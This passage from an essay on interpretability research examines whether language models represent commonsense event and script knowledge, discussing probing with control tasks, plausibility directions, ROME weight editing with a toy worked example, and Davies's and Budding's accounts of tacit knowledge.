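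The probes distinguished possible from impossible events at ceiling in late layers, and in some models in middle layers too. They distinguished likely from unlikely events better than chance but mostly below ceiling, except in some middle layers of MPT. The activations therefore contain much of the information, but there is less of it, or it is harder to extract, for likely and unlikely events, where the models' probabilities were also weaker.

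Further tests showed that the probes had learned something narrower than plausibility. A probe trained on impossible events did worse on unlikely ones. One trained only on active sentences did much worse on passive sentences, and in early layers it fell below chance. A likely explanation for the below-chance results is that the probe learned to treat a sentence that starts with an inanimate object as impossible. That works for active sentences such as "The laptop bought the teacher" but gives the wrong answer for passive ones such as "The laptop was bought by the teacher". Probes trained on both active and passive sentences did well on both, so the late layers also contain a signal that does not depend on word order.

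Good probe results are generally hard to interpret because the probe is itself trained. The activations may explicitly represent the information, or they may only identify the words, and the probe may have learned to compute the answer from them. A large neural network could learn to judge plausibility from only the words in order, and its success would not be evidence about the model under study.

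Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects information in the model's activations or the probe's own memorization. They gave each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, so that "teacher" might always be a 3 and "laptop" always a 1, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. No language model can have learned the labels, so any success on this control task comes from the probe's memorization. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Suppose two probes both get 90 percent on the real task, but one gets 85 percent on the control task and the other gets 55 percent. The first has a selectivity of 5 points and could have reached most of its accuracy through memorization. The second has a selectivity of 35 points, which is much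 better evidence that the activations contain the information being tested.

Probes of whole sentences need a different control, because arbitrary labels on sentences that never recur cannot carry over to new ones. Kauf and colleagues tested their probes on a different kind of sentence from the one used in training, which serves much the same purpose. Their design may still let information leak from training to test. Many of their sentences have a near-synonymous partner, and their description of the method does not mention keeping partners on the same side of the split. A probe might therefore have been trained on "The instructor purchased the computer" and then tested on its partner about the teacher and the laptop.

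Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for plausibility as a direction in the activations. The simplest way to find such a direction is to average the activations for possible sentences, average those for impossible ones, and subtract:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{possible}} - \bar{a}_{\text{impossible}}.$$

The projection of a new sentence's activations onto $v$ then indicates how far the sentence lies toward the possible side. The method has very little to learn, so memorization is less of a concern than with a trained classifier. Lepori and colleagues found directions separating several categories, including the possible, the impossible and the nonsensical. They concluded that models distinguish these categories more reliably than probability-based work, including that of Michaelov and colleagues, had suggested. The directions appeared in a consistent order as models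 grew and as training went on, and positions along them could be used to predict how people sort borderline sentences.

This result fits the behavior of people who half expect a painting in the museum and still reject it. A model can represent the difference between possible and impossible events in a usable form while its next-word probabilities follow the topic. The result is also the best support so far for the view that models sometimes fail to use everyday knowledge they have. But the test sentences describe single events, and a direction that tracks whether an event is possible may not help determine whether it comes before or after another one.

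Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested steps of scripts in *Probing Script Knowledge from Pre-Trained Models*. Given an activity, BERT had to pick out the steps that belong to it, choose the one that comes first, and put steps in order. They concluded that BERT captured the usual order well but contained hardly any information about which steps belong or which comes first. The proScript researchers had found nearly the opposite for T5, which was better at generating steps than at ordering them. The two tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, since T5 could write any steps instead of choosing from a given set. Jin and colleagues probed BERT by giving it tasks, both as released and after fine-tuning, so their results are mainly about behavior. The fine-tuned scores also raise the same question of how much the model learned from the task.

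### Changing the weights

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Changing the model and watching its output gives evidence about what causes that output. The best-known method comes from Meng and colleagues (2022), and Budding describes it in a philosophical paper on tacit knowledge, *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025).

Meng and colleagues first tried to find where a model stores a fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They corrupted the model's activations until it no longer answered "Paris", then restored the original activations piece by piece and noted which pieces brought the answer back. This procedure, called causal tracing, pointed to the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) in the middle layers. They proposed that these MLPs work like a lookup table, in which the activations representing the tower are the key and the MLP's output is a value that encodes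 the tower's properties.

Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), replaces one such entry. If the layer multiplies the key $k^*$ by a table of weights $W$, the new table is

$$W' = W + (v^* - Wk^*)\,u^{\top}, \qquad \text{where } u^{\top}k^* = 1.$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k^*$ gives exactly the new value $v^*$. Any key at right angles to $u$ gives the same output as before the edit. In an invented example with two numbers per key, an output of $(1, 0)$ means Paris and $(0, 1)$ means Berlin. The original table returns every key unchanged, $u$ is $(1, 0)$, and the edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Berlin.

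| Input | Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower | (1, 0) | (1, 0), Paris | (0, 1), Berlin |
| The same tower, in a paraphrase | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1), Paris | (0, 1), Berlin |
| The Brandenburg Gate | (0, 1) | (0, 1), Berlin | (0, 1), Berlin |
| The Louvre, if its key is close to the tower's | (0.8, 0) | (0.8, 0), Paris | (0, 0.8), Berlin |

In this example, the edit also changes the answer to the paraphrase and leaves the Brandenburg Gate's location unchanged, but it wrongly changes the Louvre's location. Meng and colleagues measured the first two effects in real models. Most edits carried over to paraphrases and left unrelated facts unchanged, with some exceptions in both cases. After an edit that placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, a model wrote that people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate.

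Unlike facts with one right answer, everyday knowledge often allows several. An apple can be red or green, for example, but not transparent. In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) applied a successor of ROME to judgments of whether everyday statements are plausible. The unmodified method worked poorly, so they changed which word in the statement the edit targeted and how they chose the layers. On two sets of plausibility judgments, their edited versions of GPT-2 then scored about 11 percent higher in F-score than the best fine-tuned versions. The edits also carried over to related statements and did less damage elsewhere than fine-tuning. The researchers concluded that commonsense judgments depend causally on editable weights in particular places in the model.

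The edits show that changing those weights can change the judgment, but not that the judgment was stored there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) repeated the work of Meng and colleagues. Budding reports that they found edits in other places worked about as well as edits where causal tracing had located the fact. If edits worked only where the fact was stored, editing other layers should have failed.

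The formula may explain why an edit can succeed even in a layer that did not supply the original answer, since it does not depend on where "Paris" came from. If a layer had contributed nothing to the answer, $Wk^*$ would be zero, and the edit would still make the layer output the value for Berlin whenever the key appeared. Later layers would read that value and could override whatever the earlier ones had supplied. A successful edit is therefore good evidence that the layer's output can influence the answer and that paraphrases reach the layer with similar keys, but poor evidence about how the unedited model reached its answer. Another possibility is that several layers store the same information and changing one of them is enough. The two explanations are hard to tell apart with edits alone, and Gupta and colleagues' conclusion about location is open to the same doubt.

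### One structure or many associations

A model could pass every test above without containing anything that corresponds to a script. It might have thousands of separate associations between phrases, such as "order" with "waiter", "bill" with "tip", and "finished eating" with "paid". Or it might have something that works as a single piece of knowledge about restaurants and supplies the answer however the question is put. In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies set out what this second possibility would require, in an account of tacit knowledge. His account concerns how a system can be guided by a rule that is written down nowhere in it, whereas Polanyi's concerns what people cannot put into words.

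Behavior alone cannot settle this. Quine had raised the problem in 1970 against Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know the rules of their grammar, because many different sets of rules describe the same behavior equally well. In Budding's example, a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might be following the shape of the ears or the shape of the pupils. Davies's answer was to look at causes inside the system. He required three things, which Budding explains with a small network that answers "Paris" or "Berlin" to questions about tourist sights:

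- Semantic description. The inputs and outputs must mean something. Several different inputs may express the same fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.
- Causal systematicity. One and the same mechanism inside the system must produce the answers to all the inputs that share a fact. A network that had memorized each question separately would give the same answers and fail this condition.
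- Syntactic structure. All the inputs that share a fact must have some common physical property which sends them to that mechanism.

Researchers can distinguish the shared mechanism from memorization by intervening on the model. Changing the shared mechanism should change the answers to every question about the Eiffel Tower, while changing one memorized answer should affect only that answer.

Davies thought that neural networks fail the last condition. In such a network, the word "coffee" has a different pattern of activations in "a cup of coffee" than in "drinking coffee", so no single property marks all the inputs about coffee, and nothing guarantees that they trigger the same mechanism. On this view, the network has many overlapping associations, which may be enough to produce all of its good answers.

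Budding argues that Davies's requirement is too strict. Language models represent words with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers, so inputs about the same fact have similar but not identical representations, and this similarity can be enough for the same mechanism to process them. Budding cites the editing experiments as evidence that this happens. An edit made with one sentence about the Eiffel Tower changes the answers to paraphrases and mostly leaves other facts unchanged, as expected if the paraphrases share a mechanism. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. It comes from an early model, the edits are imperfect, and Hase and colleagues' result means that causal tracing may not find the mechanism even if there is one.

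The argument for closeness is convincing, and the toy example above illustrates it, since the paraphrase changed with the original only because their keys were similar. The argument for a shared mechanism is weaker. An edit creates a new common cause for the answers to the tower prompt and its paraphrases, so they would change together even if the unedited model had produced each by a separate route. Disabling an existing part of the model and finding that all the related answers fail at once would be better evidence.

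Other results fit the associative view better. The low correlations described earlier between a sentence and its near-synonym are hard to explain if both go through one mechanism, though they may partly reflect the rarity of individual words. The preference for "medication" over "guest" is also hard to explain this way, because it looks like an association with the topic overriding what is possible. Kauf and colleagues concluded that learning to predict words gives models a great deal of knowledge about events but does not make that knowledge consistent. However, Lepori and colleagues' directions apply to many different sentences, which an isolated association could not produce. The two views could also both be right about different kinds of knowledge. The distinction between living things and objects may be a shared structure that applies to thousands of sentences, while knowledge of who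 usually scolds whom remains piecemeal.

There is also a dispute about whether any of this counts as knowledge. Knowing the capital of France seems to require the concept of a capital. Philosophers have also argued that a belief can be used for many purposes, while a tacit state serves only a narrow one, such as forming sentences. Budding leaves the question aside. It matters in practice for everyday knowledge, because a model that can explain that a car wash needs the car, and then advises its user to walk there, has information that it uses for one purpose but not another.

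### From single events to scripts

Most of this evidence concerns single events or isolated facts. Kauf and colleagues left sequences of events to future work. In the studies described here, only Jin and colleagues examined the steps of an activity, and they did not intervene on the model's weights or activations, so none of the intervention experiments involved a script.

An experiment on the restaurant script would have to change whatever in the model represents that diners pay before leaving. The change should then affect the probability the model assigns to "she paid and left" against "she left and paid", the steps it lists for a restaurant visit, and its explanation of why a waiter runs after a customer. It should not affect the model's knowledge that soup is eaten with a spoon.

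It is harder to decide whether a change to what a model knows about paying in restaurants should also affect haircuts and taxi rides, where people also pay at the end. Davies's condition is relative to a pattern, so researchers have to choose the pattern first. A model might have a general entry for paying after a service, much as Bower and colleagues proposed a general script for visiting any health professional. A change made through restaurant sentences should then spread to haircuts, but a researcher who expected a separate restaurant script would record the spread as damage. Bower and colleagues could use people's memory errors to see which scripts share an entry. In a model, the spread itself would be the evidence, provided that the researchers had worked out beforehand which pattern each hypothesis predicts.
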